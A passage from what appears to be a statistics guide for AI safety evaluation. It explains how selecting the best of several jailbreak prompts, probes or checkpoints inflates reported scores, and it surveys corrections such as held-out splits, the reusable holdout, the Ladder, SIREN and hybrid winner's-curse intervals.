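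A researcher can therefore let a search accept changes freely and still report honest results by scoring the starting and final candidates on unused items. In Hu and Tang's runs, scoring on 64 unused questions removed the average bias. This method does not help a researcher who needs trustworthy scores during the search, for example to decide when to stop.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed a way to consult the same held-out set repeatedly. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the researcher and the held-out set (which they call the holdout). The researcher may use a separate training set freely, but sees only the algorithm's answers about the holdout. For each candidate, it does the following:

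1. Calculate the candidate's average score on the training set and on the holdout.
2. Compare the difference with a threshold, such as four percentage points, after adding some random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, return the training score.
4. Otherwise, return the holdout score with random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

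Suppose a prompt succeeds on 37% of the training requests and 35% of the holdout requests. The algorithm will probably return 37%, so the researcher learns only that the two scores are close. If the holdout score is 28%, the algorithm will probably return a figure near 28% and use up one unit of the budget.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics that reveal very little about any one person in a dataset. Here, the noise keeps the answers from depending much on any one holdout item, so a researcher has difficulty designing candidates that exploit the quirks of individual items.

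In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result. The reported accuracy could still be up to four points off, because the algorithm returns the training score when it is within four points of the holdout score. When Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the attributes a weak connection to the label, the procedure still found a good classifier.

In theory, the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them trigger step 4. But the proof requires about 1.3 million holdout items to guarantee answers within ten points for 80 candidates with 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. A standard bound requires about 400 items for 80 candidates fixed in advance. The experiment worked with 10,000 items because Dwork and colleagues used less noise than the proof requires, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

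*The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes an algorithm that reveals even less. It answers only yes or no when a researcher submits a hypothesis for confirmation, and it can handle a wider range of hypotheses. This makes it better suited to a final check on a claim than to a search that needs scores to guide it.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's design suits a search in which only the best score so far matters. They wanted competition organisers to be able to show entrants their progress without letting them exploit small chance differences. The organiser sets a margin, such as five points, and handles each submission as follows:

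1. Score the submission on the hidden items.
2. If it beats the last published score by more than the margin, round its score to the nearest multiple of the margin and publish it.
3. Otherwise, show the last published score again.

With a five-point margin, an entrant with a published score of 35% still sees 35% after a new submission gets 39%. The published score can rise only about 20 times, however many submissions the entrant makes, which limits how much anyone can learn about the hidden answers.

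Choosing the margin in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. This version requires an improvement of one standard error, calculated from the item-by-item differences between the new submission and the previous best. In a simulation of the majority-vote trick with 4,000 hidden labels, it produced a small bias, while publishing every score produced a large one.

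They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real machine learning contest on Kaggle. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system. This shows that withholding small improvements need not disrupt a contest, but it was a weak test of whether doing so prevents overfitting, because the original contest had little of it.

The Ladder also needs many items for a strong guarantee. Blum and Hardt's bound requires more than 30,000 items to keep the published score within ten points of the best true score over 80 submissions, with 95% confidence. These bounds allow for the worst possible sequence of submissions, so the error in ordinary searches may be much smaller.

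Small sets can still fail in practice. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, simulated a contest with about 40 leaderboard items and 1,000 useless attributes. They tried each attribute alone, kept the one that produced the last published improvement, and then repeated the search by adding each remaining attribute to those already kept. After ten rounds, the model's error on the Ladder leaderboard was about 0.4. Its error on new data should have been close to 1, the error from always guessing the average.

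They call this an attack, but it closely resembles ordinary tuning, in which a researcher adds one change at a time and keeps what helps. Their remedy is to publish an average over random resamples of the leaderboard data, which makes it harder to see which change caused a small improvement.

The protection also weakens if one person can open several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A lab would face a similar problem if many researchers or AI agents got separate feedback from the same test and shared it.

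### Why large benchmarks have held up

Thousands of researchers have reused the same public test sets for years, so in theory, scores on them might be very inflated. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked two of the most heavily used, the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They built new test sets by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could, then tested old and new models on them.

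Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the ranking of the models hardly changed. Each point of improvement on the original test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If later models had gained mainly by exploiting the original images, their advantage should have shrunk on the new ones.

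Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. To test this for ImageNet, they made three versions of the new test set from the same pool, varying how many human labellers had to agree that an image belonged in its category. Average accuracy ranged from 12 points below the original score to 2 points above it. Small differences in how people select images can therefore explain a drop that looks like overfitting. But because the new images were not a random sample from the original source, the study cannot rule out that every model's original score was inflated by roughly the same amount.

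Kaggle data avoid that problem. Most competitions randomly split the test items into a public part, used to give entrants feedback during the contest, and a private part, used to pick the winner afterwards. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores across 120 competitions and found little overfitting, typically less than one percentage point of accuracy even among the top submissions. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also reports that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variation.

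The exceptions matter more for safety research. One competition with a large gap had only 90 public test items. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, so its effective sample was far smaller. By contrast, the smallest public test set among the four most popular accuracy competitions had 3,171 items.

The size of the test set is part of the explanation, since chance affects scores less on a large set. Recht and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Researchers train their models in similar ways, so the models make similar mistakes and their scores differ less by chance. Researchers may also unintentionally follow something like the Ladder by building only on clear improvements. The study offers little evidence for preferring either of these.

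### Small safety test sets

Many safety tests are more like Hu and Tang's searches than like ImageNet. Maple and colleagues tuned and scored jailbreaks on 100 requests, and the role-play dataset that Bajwa and Poesio used for deception probes had 54 examples. A success rate measured on 100 requests can have a standard error of up to five percentage points, compared with at most half a point for 10,000 requests.

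The other reasons for optimism apply only partly. Rewrites of one jailbreak share many of their errors, but so did the rewritten instructions in Hu and Tang's study, and their scores were still badly inflated. A researcher who builds only on clear improvements has some of the Ladder's protection, but an automated search that keeps any improvement, however small, has none.

Hu and Tang's results for 64 and 256 questions suggest that a search of about 20 rounds on 100 items would inflate the score by roughly two to seven points. This range is the best available guide, but it is rough because their tasks had fixed correct answers and did not involve jailbreaks or probes. Random variation in a model's answers or a judge's verdicts could make the inflation larger. An error of that size would hardly affect a claim that an attack raises the success rate from 10% to 80%, but it could account for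 all of a five-point improvement from the latest refinement.

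## Splitting the data and confirming on fresh material

Held-out items give an unbiased score even after a long search, as long as they had no influence on the search. For the researcher with ten prompts, the procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the candidates, the judge and the rule for choosing a winner.
2. Score every candidate on the selection set and choose the winner.
3. Freeze the choice by recording it before looking at any held-out result.
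4. Score the winner once on the held-out set, and report that score however it turns out.

Splitting the data works because the held-out score of any fixed candidate k is unbiased. The choice of candidate depends only on the selection set, which is independent of the held-out items, so the chosen candidate's held-out score is unbiased too.

average held-out score of k = true value of k

average held-out score of k when k wins = average held-out score of k

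Whichever candidate wins, its held-out score is right on average. Its score on the selection set tends to be too high, because it won partly through luck on that set.

If the researcher runs the winning prompt on 100 new requests, its expected score is 30%, and about 95% of the time the score will fall within nine points of that. The new score doesn't have the seven-point bias, but it has as much chance error as any other score on 100 requests. About one time in 20, it will be higher than the original 37%.

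Freezing the choice matters because it is tempting to revisit a disappointing result. A researcher who also tries the runner-up on the new requests and reports the better of the two scores has used the held-out set for selection, and the reported score is 2.6 points too high on average. Before reading the test results in one analysis, Chang and colleagues saved their checkpoint choices to a file and computed its hash, a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change.

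### What has to be fresh

Items can be new to the researcher without being independent of the selection set. Suppose 20 of the 100 held-out requests are light rewordings of selection requests, and the winning prompt gets the same result on both versions of each. The lucky results on those requests carry over, so about 1.4 of the original seven points of inflation remain. Each group of near-duplicates should therefore stay on the same side of the split.

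Separating questions by item number is not enough to keep duplicates out of the held-out set. Hu and Tang did this, then found that 12 held-out questions also appeared word for word in the pool they had used for everything else. The duplicates had little effect on the results. At most two of the 600 held-out questions were affected in any run, and dropping all 12 changed the measured benefit of a larger selection set from 10.5 points to 10.4 in one setting and from 6.4 to 6.2 in another.

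Chang and colleagues' maths data contained several rewritten versions of the same original question, so they assigned each original question, with all its versions, to either training or validation. When they later built a larger validation set, they also removed questions that shared too many five-word sequences with earlier data, and kept only one from each group of questions that differed only in their numbers.

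The same rule applies to items built from one source. If a researcher writes five harmful requests from each of 20 news stories, all five from a story should go on the same side of the split. For a deception probe, all the answers from one role-play scenario should stay together, and so should all the tokens of one answer.

Grouped items also provide less information than the same number of independent items. If results within each group of five have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average triples. The margin of error on 100 requests then grows from 9 points to about 16, so a researcher who ignores the grouping will report an interval that is much too narrow.

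Filtering requests before splitting them can bias both halves. Suppose a jailbreak prompt works 50% of the time on half of all requests and 10% of the time on the other half, for an average of 30%. A researcher runs it once on each request, keeps the requests on which it succeeded and divides them at random into two sets. Most of the kept requests are ones on which the prompt works 50% of the time, so its true success rate on either set is about 43% instead of 30%. Collecting new answers to those requests won't correct this. The researcher has to split before filtering, or draw new requests that no attack has filtered. If a judge decides what counts as a success, the new answers also need fresh verdicts.

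A clean split measures only how the winner performs on more items from the same source. If all 200 requests are in English and concern chemistry, the held-out score is no evidence about requests in Chinese or requests about fraud. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probe, for example, was nearly perfect in cross-validation but much weaker on one of the outside datasets. Researchers need items from a new setting to test the winner there, and they may also need such items in the selection set to choose well for that setting.

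### How to divide the items

Items used for selection can't also be used for scoring. Suppose the researcher has 200 requests, and the true success rates of the ten prompts have a spread of 4.6 points. Hu and Tang's formula gives the winner's true lead over the average prompt as h² × σ × κ, which grows with the size of the selection set. The table compares this lead with the held-out score's 95% margin of error at a 30% success rate, both in percentage points.

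| Requests for choosing | Requests for scoring | Winner's true lead | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 2.9 | ±6.7 |
| 50 | 150 | 4.1 | ±7.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.0 | ±9.0 |
| 150 | 50 | 5.5 | ±12.7 |
| 180 | 20 | 5.7 | ±20.1 |

An even split is a sensible default. Moving 50 requests from scoring to choosing would improve the chosen prompt by only half a point and widen the margin of error by almost four points. Someone who doesn't need to know how good the chosen prompt is can use all 200 requests for choosing, which raises the lead to 5.8 points. If the prompts are nearly equal, using more requests for choosing gains almost nothing, so most of them are better used for scoring.

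Chang and colleagues measured how much extra selection data helped. In their maths runs, checkpoints chosen with 32 validation questions scored 0.31 points below the last checkpoints. The gap shrank to 0.26 points with 64 questions, 0.17 with 128 and 0.07 with 256, so each doubling closed it by at most a tenth of a point. In their newly trained commonsense runs, going from 32 questions to 1,024 improved the chosen checkpoint by 0.87 points. That is a small gain for 32 times as much data, although a team whose candidates differ more could expect a larger one.

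When a report claims an improvement over an older method, the researcher should score both methods on the same held-out items. Only the items on which their results differ affect the comparison. If the results differ on 10% of items, the difference in scores has a standard error of about √(0.1 / n), where n is the number of held-out items. With 100 items, that is 3.2 percentage points, compared with 6.5 if each method had a 30% success rate and was tested on its own 100 items. Detecting a three-point improvement at two standard errors would still take about 440 shared items.

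### Using every item for both purposes

*Cross-fitting* avoids permanently setting aside half the data. The researcher splits the 200 requests into halves A and B, chooses on A and scores on B, then chooses on B and scores on A. Averaging the two held-out scores means every request is used for scoring once.

The average estimates how well a winner would do, on average, if someone repeated the search with 100 selection requests. It describes the selection procedure rather than any one prompt. If prompt four wins on A and prompt seven wins on B, for example, the average combines the scores of two different prompts.

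It is less obvious when prompt four wins on both halves. The cross-fitted score is then prompt four's score on all 200 requests, and prompt four won because it did well on both halves. With ten equally good prompts, the same prompt wins twice about one time in ten, and its cross-fitted score then averages 37%. The other nine times, each winner did not come first on the half used to score it, and the cross-fitted score averages 29.2%. The overall average is 30%, so cross-fitting is unbiased for the procedure, but it does not remove the upward bias when someone reports the score as prompt four's own success rate.

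A researcher who cross-fits will usually make the final choice on all 200 requests. In the example with real differences between prompts, that winner leads the average prompt by 5.8 points, while winners chosen on 100 requests lead by 5.0, so the cross-fitted score underestimates the final choice by about 0.8 points. Splitting the requests into ten parts reduces this gap to 0.1 points. The researcher chooses on 180 requests and scores on the other 20, repeats this for each part, and averages the scores.

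*Nested cross-validation* extends the idea to candidates that need training, such as probes. With 500 labelled statements and 32 layers, it could work as follows:

1. Divide the statements into five outer parts of 100 and set one aside.
2. Divide the other 400 into five inner parts of 80. For each layer, train a probe on four of them and score it on the fifth, rotating until each part has had its turn.
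3. Choose the layer with the best average inner score and retrain its probe on all 400 statements.
4. Score that probe on the 100 statements set aside.
5. Repeat with each of the other outer parts and average the five outer scores.

The layer is chosen using the inner scores, so the highest inner score is inflated. The outer scores avoid this inflation if every step that used the labels happened inside the loop, including any filtering of features and the choice of alarm threshold. Like cross-fitting, nested cross-validation scores a procedure, which in this example is training a probe and choosing its layer with 400 statements. The chosen layer may be different in each of the five outer rounds. The example takes 805 training runs, which is practical for small probes but not for fine-tuning language models.

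A third option is to repeat a random split many times, as Chang and colleagues did with 200 splits of their test questions. Repetition removes the luck of any one split but adds no new questions, so they averaged the 200 results within each training run before calculating any interval. Treating the splits as 200 separate experiments would have made the result look far more certain than it was.

In a simulation with 500 items, Zhang and colleagues found that using five splits instead of one narrowed the confidence interval by 22%. Going from five splits to ten narrowed it by another 4%. If ten splits were worth ten independent experiments, the interval would have shrunk by 68%. Repeated splits also score the selection procedure rather than a single candidate, unless the researcher chose the candidate beforehand using other data. The plain four-step procedure is still the right way to score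 one chosen prompt.

### SIREN

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed a way to calculate a valid interval from repeated splits. SIREN, short for "Selection-aware Inference for Repeated-split Evaluation", starts after a search for better prompts or programs has finished:

1. Freeze a shortlist of candidates that the search produced.
2. Take a pool of items that the search never used, and split it at random into a selection part and a held-out part.
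3. Score the shortlist on the selection part and turn the scores into weights, with higher weights for better candidates.
4. Score the shortlist on the held-out part and calculate the weighted average.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, ten times in the main experiments, and average the results.
6. Calculate an interval with a bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by simulating other samples of items.

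Step 3 is a soft form of selection. If candidate k scores s on the selection part, as a fraction between 0 and 1, its weight is

exp(s / τ) / (the sum of the same expression over all candidates)

The setting τ controls how strongly the weights favour the top-scoring candidate. With τ at 0.1, a prompt that scores 37% gets about four times the weight of one that scores 23%. With τ at 1, it gets only 15% more. The weighted average is the expected score of a candidate picked at random, with the weights as probabilities.

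The bootstrap has to account for both ways an item can affect the result: directly changing a candidate's score when it is in the held-out part, and changing the weights when it is in the selection part. SIREN adds up both effects for each item across all the splits. It then subtracts the average total from each item's total, multiplies the difference by a random draw from the standard normal distribution, and sums the results. Doing this 2,000 times shows how much the estimate would vary with a different sample of items, without rerunning the search or any split.

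In simulations with 100 to 2,000 items and two to ten candidates, Zhang and colleagues found that the nominal 95% interval contained the true value in 93.9% to 95.9% of trials.

They also tested why soft selection is needed, using two candidates of varying similarity. When each split picked the higher scorer, coverage fell as low as 89.8% for candidates that were close but not equal. A small change in the scores can then switch the winner and make the estimate jump. The bootstrap did not capture these jumps and underestimated the standard deviation by up to about 15%. With soft selection, the weights change gradually, and coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

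Another simulation compared two systems, one with three candidates and one with 50, on 500 items. Both had a true accuracy of 59.6%. Reporting each system's best score overstated accuracy by 1.5 points with three candidates and 4.0 points with 50, and the system with 50 came out ahead 94% of the time. SIREN's average error was at most 0.3 points for any number of candidates. It also never produced a winner, but it required the two systems' 95% intervals not to overlap, which is a much stricter test than comparing two scores.

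The results on real models are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 language models on the maths and law questions of MMLU-Pro. With two search methods and four budgets, this gave 176 combinations, each with a shortlist of six or ten candidates. Measured against their reference values, the winner's ordinary score was too high by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. SIREN was right about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 167 of the 176 cases, compared with 109 for the winner's score.

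However, SIREN was bound to come close to the reference values, because they came from applying its own soft selection to the same recorded answers, with 100,000 random splits instead of ten. The experiments also set τ to 1, which gives the candidates nearly equal weights, so the reference was close to the average score of the shortlist.

For Qwen2.5-7B on maths, with the smallest budget and random search, the default prompt scored 32.5% and the best prompt on the shortlist scored 32.4%. Picking the best prompt on one part of the data and scoring it on the other gave 32.3%, averaged over ten splits. SIREN reported 21.3%. A developer who deploys the winning prompt should expect about 32%, since 21.3% is the score for picking from the shortlist almost at random.

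Because the selection rules differ, the paper also includes a fairer comparison that measures each method against a fresh-data target for its own rule. In that comparison, the average absolute error was 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both got the direction right in 165 of the 176 cases. Most of the apparent bias in the main comparison therefore seems to come from the difference in rules. With more than 1,000 evaluation questions and at most ten candidates, there was probably little selection inflation to remove.

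SIREN's guarantee requires items that are independent draws from one source and were not used in the search. It also requires a fixed shortlist and a smooth selection rule, which excludes simply taking the top scorer. The theory assumes that the number of items is large relative to the number of candidates and splits. It also treats the finished search as given, so the interval leaves out how much the result would vary if the search were run again. Within those limits, SIREN is useful for comparing systems after searches of different sizes, with a τ that matches how people will actually choose, but it is unsuitable for estimating the success rate of one particular jailbreak.

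### Checking a long search with 64 items

A researcher running a search over many rounds may only want to know how much it has really gained. Hu and Tang tested an audit for this purpose. After 19 rounds, they scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 questions that the search had never used, and reported the difference. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a search with 16 selection questions nominally uses on its candidates.

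They checked the audit's estimate of the gain and the search's own estimate against 300 other held-out questions. The table shows the typical error in percentage points, measured as root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight.

| Source of the reported gain | 16 selection questions | 64 selection questions | 256 selection questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search's own scores | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
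| Audit on 16 questions | 10.7 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| Audit on 32 questions | 7.7 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| Audit on 64 questions | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Audit on 128 questions | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

When searches used 16 questions for selection, their own scores overstated the gain by 10.8 points on average. The 64-question audit removed that bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. But the average true gain in those searches was only 6.2 points, so a single audit could easily miss a real gain or show one where there was none. Hu and Tang estimate that confirming gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

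The search's own scores can be more accurate than the audit. For searches with 256 selection questions, those scores had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for the 64-question audit. But the search scores were too high by 1.8 points on average, and repeating the whole experiment would not remove that bias. The audit's errors go in both directions, so averaging over several runs with separate audit questions would reduce them.

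An audit also stays unbiased only as long as its results don't influence the search, so repeated checks need either new questions each time or a procedure that protects the held-out data, such as the reusable holdout.

### What to report

To judge a selected result, a reader first needs to know how many candidates the researcher tried, including those from abandoned rounds and discarded settings. The report should also state which items, judge and rule the researcher used to choose the winner, and when the choice became final.

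A paper should publish the held-out score and its standard error alongside the score used for selection, as Hu and Tang recommend. The gap between the two scores gives only a rough idea of the inflation, because with 100 requests in each set, chance alone could easily move the gap by several points.

Researchers should say what the interval covers. Chang and colleagues used 1,024 validation questions to choose checkpoints for one group of maths runs, and the chosen checkpoints beat the last ones by 0.35 points. Resampling the test questions gave a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.76, while resampling the combinations of model and settings gave one from −0.36 to 1.34. The first interval accounts for variation in the questions and the second for variation in models and settings, but neither accounts for both.

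The report should make clear whether the score measures the selection procedure, as it does with cross-fitting, nested cross-validation or SIREN, or the selected winner, as it does with a single split. For the ten prompts, a complete report could be as short as this: "We tried ten prompts on 100 requests and kept the one with the highest success rate, 37%. We then ran it once on 100 new requests from the same source, using the same judge, and it succeeded on 31% (95% interval for new requests: 22% to 40%)."

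## Correcting a winner's score without new data

Researchers can't always confirm a winner on fresh items. The developer may have withdrawn the model, or new items may need expensive human labels. Researchers can instead split the existing items, using some to choose the winner and the rest to score it, but choosing on less data makes the choice worse. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, measured this loss in simulations based on a job-training experiment at 13 sites. When they chose the best site on half the data instead of all of it, the chosen site's true effect on earnings was $514 lower on average, a drop of more than a quarter.

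Statisticians have developed several corrections that use only the data used to pick the winner. To compare them, suppose the ten prompts scored 37, 35, 33, 32, 31, 29, 28, 27, 25 and 23 successes on 100 requests each, with independent errors and a standard error of 4.6 points per score. These scores are typical of ten prompts that all have a true success rate of 30%, but the researcher doesn't know the true rates.

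The ordinary 95% interval for the winner is 37% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 28% to 46%, which happens to contain 30%. But when ten prompts are equally good, the interval misses the winner's true rate whenever any of the ten scores is more than 1.96 standard errors too high. The probability of this is 1 − 0.975^10, or 22%, instead of 5%.

### Intervals that hold for every candidate at once

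One solution is to widen all ten intervals until there is a 95% chance that every one of them contains its prompt's true rate. The winner's interval is then right at least 95% of the time, whichever prompt wins. These are called simultaneous intervals, and they have the form

score ± c × e

where e is the standard error and c is larger than the usual 1.96. With the Bonferroni correction, each of the ten intervals may miss 0.5% of the time, so c is 2.8 and the winner's interval is 24% to 50%. The multiplier grows slowly. For independent errors, Andrews and colleagues give 2.24 for two candidates and 3.28 for 50.

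Bonferroni makes the intervals wider than necessary if the candidates' errors are correlated. A bootstrap of the maximum avoids this by estimating c from the results themselves:

1. Draw 100 requests at random from the original 100, with replacement, keeping all ten prompts' results on each request together.
2. For each prompt, calculate how far its new score is from its original score, in standard errors.
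3. Record the largest of the ten distances, ignoring signs.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and set c to the value that 95% of the recorded distances stay below.

If the errors of every pair of prompts had a correlation of 0.9, c would be about 2.4 and the interval would be 26% to 48%.

Andrews and colleagues point out that simultaneous intervals keep their coverage guarantee however the researcher chooses among the candidates. A researcher who reports the runner-up because it is easier to read can use the runner-up's interval. But the list of candidates has to be complete and fixed in advance. If the researcher writes an eleventh prompt after studying the first ten results, counting it as one more candidate does not restore the guarantee.

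The method also doesn't improve the estimate of the winner's success rate, since the interval is still centred on 37%. The interval stays just as wide when the winner is far ahead and there is little to correct. The best site in the job-training experiment had such a lead, but its simultaneous interval was still 47% longer than the ordinary one.

*Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) reduces this waste by ruling out candidates too far behind to have had a realistic chance of winning, then correcting only for the rest. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) also concentrates on the winner and the candidates close behind it. Neither method would help much with the ten prompts, because most of them could plausibly have won.

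### Shrinking the winner towards the average

Shrinkage does change the estimate. It uses the formula from Hu and Tang's work, in which h² is the share of the variance in measured scores that reflects real differences:

corrected score = average score + h² × (winner's score − average score)

The researcher doesn't know h² but can estimate it by subtracting the variance that noise would produce from the variance of the measured scores:

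h² = (variance of scores − e²) / variance of scores

The researcher estimates h² by subtracting e² from the variance of the scores, and sets it to zero if the result is negative. The ten scores here have a variance of 19.6 and e² is 21, so h² is zero and the corrected score is the average, 30%.

That is exactly right, but ten prompts are too few to rely on it. If all ten are equally good, the variance of their scores will still exceed 21 about 44% of the time by chance, and the method will then correct too little. If the true spread between prompts equals the noise, h² should be 0.5, but the variance of ten scores is so uncertain that estimates from 0.05 to 0.66 would be unremarkable.

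When the prompts are tested on the same requests, their total scores are also not enough to estimate e, which should include only the part of the error that differs between prompts. To estimate this part for two prompts, Hu and Tang subtract one prompt's result from the other's on each request, then divide the variance of these differences by twice the number of requests. Suppose the ten prompts had the same totals as before, but two prompts typically gave different results on only 15% of requests. Then e² would be about 7 instead of 21, h² would be 0.63, and the winner's corrected score would be 34%, a correction of three points instead of seven.

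With thousands of candidates, a researcher can drop the assumption that true performance follows a normal distribution. The statistician Bradley Efron proposed a way to do this in 2011, using a result known as Tweedie's formula. As *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* explains, the formula needs only the distribution of the measured scores. If z is a candidate's score in standard errors and p(z) is the density of all candidates' scores at that point, then

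corrected z = z + slope of log p(z)

The density falls as z rises above the bulk of the scores, so the slope there is negative and the correction lowers the winner's score. Researchers estimate the slope by sorting the scores into bins and fitting a smooth curve to the counts.

The best of the 32,000 useless SAE features from earlier scored about four standard errors above zero. The features' scores follow the standard normal curve, whose log density has a slope of about −4 at that point, so adding the slope to the score corrects it to about zero. With real features, a researcher would have to estimate the slope from the scores. Scores are sparsest near the top, so the correction is least certain for the top feature. False discovery rate control helps decide which features to keep but does not correct their effect sizes.

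If the assumed distribution of true performance is right, shrinkage needs no further correction for selection, because learning which candidate won doesn't change the best estimate of its performance. But its accuracy depends heavily on that assumption. Andrews and colleagues tested shrinkage with a normal distribution in simulations based on children's economic prospects in neighbourhoods of 50 US urban areas. The intervals contained the true value 1% of the time in one area and over 80% in another, and they did worse on average where the normal distribution fitted poorly.

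In their loops, Hu and Tang estimated h² from a search's own records and used it to shrink the winners' leads over the other candidates in the same round. With 16 questions, shrinkage brought the average lead to within 0.6 points of its held-out value, compared with 5.0 points without it. The estimate of h² from any single run was imprecise, though, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21.

Hu and Tang also applied the correction to the total gain reported by each of 151 complete runs with 16 questions. It removed most of the average overstatement, but within individual combinations of model and task, the average error still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. They attribute this to error that all the candidates share, which their audit on unused questions can reveal but comparing the candidates with one another can't.

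### Asking what a win is worth

Another approach accounts for the fact that the researcher reports this prompt only because it won. If errors are independent, the prompt won because it scored above the runner-up's 35%. The researcher therefore looks for the true success rates that would make 37% a typical score only among batches where the prompt scores above 35%.

For a possible true rate μ (mu), the calculation uses the ratio

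(chance of scoring above 37%) / (chance of scoring above 35%)

The best estimate is the value of μ that makes this ratio one half. With a true rate of 31%, the prompt would score above 37% about 9.5% of the time and above 35% about 19% of the time. The first probability is half the second, so the estimate is about 31%. The values of μ that make the ratio 0.025 and 0.975 are the ends of a 95% interval.

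The estimate is good, but the interval runs from −2% to 45% because the method conditions on the win and doesn't account for how unlikely the win was. Suppose the prompt's true rate were only 10%, with the same standard error. It would almost never score above 35%, but when it did, it would usually do so by very little, and about 8% of those scores would be above 37%. The method therefore can't rule out that a narrow win came from a poor prompt by extreme luck.

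The table shows how much depends on the runner-up when the winner scores 37%. The hybrid intervals use a refinement explained below.

| Runner-up's score | Conditional estimate | Conditional 95% interval | Hybrid 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 37% | 27% to 46% | 26% to 46% |
| 35% | 31% | −2% to 45% | 21% to 45% |
| 36% | 23% | −41% to 44% | 21% to 44% |

With a ten-point lead, the conditional interval is almost the same as the ordinary one. But if the runner-up has 36 successes instead of 35, the estimate falls by eight points. Andrews and colleagues note that the conditional interval's average length is infinite, because very close races produce extremely long intervals.

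Their hybrid method first rules out absurd values by calculating a simultaneous interval with a very high confidence level, 99.5% by default. For the ten prompts, this interval is 21% to 53%. The method then repeats the conditional calculation, assuming the true rate is inside that interval, and widens the result slightly to allow for the 0.5% chance that it isn't. The final interval is never longer than the 99.5% simultaneous one. When the winner is far ahead, the final interval extends at most about 2.00 standard errors either way, compared with 1.96 for the ordinary interval.

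The hybrid does much less to stabilise the estimate. When the runner-up scores 36%, the hybrid estimate is 24%, only one percentage point above the conditional estimate.

In the neighbourhood data, the average interval was 1.1 percentile points wide with no correction, 3.6 with the hybrid and 21.5 with the conditional method. The hybrid's intervals are narrower than the conditional ones, but its guarantee is weaker. A conditional interval is right 95% of the time among the batches where prompt four wins, and the same holds for every other prompt. A hybrid interval is right at least 95% of the time overall but may be right less often when a particular prompt wins. The stronger guarantee matters if, for instance, a developer would deploy only prompt four and wants to know how reliable the interval is when that prompt wins. Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid unless there is a reason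 like this to need the stronger guarantee.

The job-training experiment shows that these methods barely change an estimate when the winner is far ahead. One site in San Jose appeared to raise participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, but when the US government tried to copy its programme at 12 other sites, the estimated effect was −$1,135. The conditional and hybrid corrections changed the San Jose estimate by at most $3, because San Jose was so far ahead in the original experiment. The corrected result still predicted a positive effect at the new sites, so the winner's curse can't explain the failure. The original report had left out the standard errors, so Andrews and colleagues had to reconstruct them, but the conclusion would change only if the true ones were at least 1.7 times as large.

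Both methods assume roughly normal errors with known variances and correlations, and a winner chosen by the highest score. The normal approximation could be poor for a jailbreak that succeeds on two requests out of 100. In one comparison on non-normal data, *Locally Simultaneous Inference* found that conditional methods gave much shorter intervals than its own method, but those intervals contained the true value less often than their stated confidence level, though this improved with more data. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) extends the hybrid to some other distributions. For normal errors, *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) found that the hybrid's intervals were shorter on average than locally simultaneous ones in every setting it simulated.

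*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) gets shorter conditional intervals by adding randomness to the choice of winner. A close rival sometimes wins instead of the top scorer, so a narrow lead has less influence on the interval. The paper sets the amount of randomness so that the chosen candidates are still good. The method suits a researcher who hasn't yet committed to a winner.

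### Resampling fewer items than the data contain

A bootstrap can also estimate the inflation by repeating the selection on resamples of the existing data. The researcher draws 100 requests with replacement from the original 100, finds the prompt that scores highest on the draw, and subtracts that prompt's score on the original requests from its score on the draw. The average difference over thousands of draws is the estimate.

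This ordinary bootstrap underestimates the inflation when candidates are tied or nearly tied. The ten prompts are equally good, but on the original requests they scored between 23% and 37%. The bootstrap treats those scores as the true rates, so it assumes that the best prompt has a real advantage of seven points over the average, and real differences reduce inflation. For ten equally good prompts, the bootstrap would estimate the inflation at about 5 points on average instead of 7. Using more requests doesn't solve the problem, because the chance gaps between the prompts shrink at the same rate as the noise in each draw.

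Drawing fewer items than the data contain makes the noise in each draw larger, while the gaps stay the same. The accidental head start then matters less. The researcher scales the result back to the size of the full data set:

correction = √(m/N) × average of (winner's score in the draw − the same candidate's score on all N items)

where N is the number of items and m is the smaller number drawn. Each draw keeps all the candidates' results on an item together, so the method allows for any correlation between them.

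Xu and colleagues use this method in their leaderboard audit, setting m to N^0.9 by default, which is 63 for 100 requests. With ten equally good prompts, the correction would average about 5.5 points, which would lower the winner's score to 31.5%. Drawing only ten requests would raise the correction to 6.7 points. Their proof that the bias becomes negligible requires m/N to shrink toward zero as the data set grows, but with 100 requests it is still 63%.

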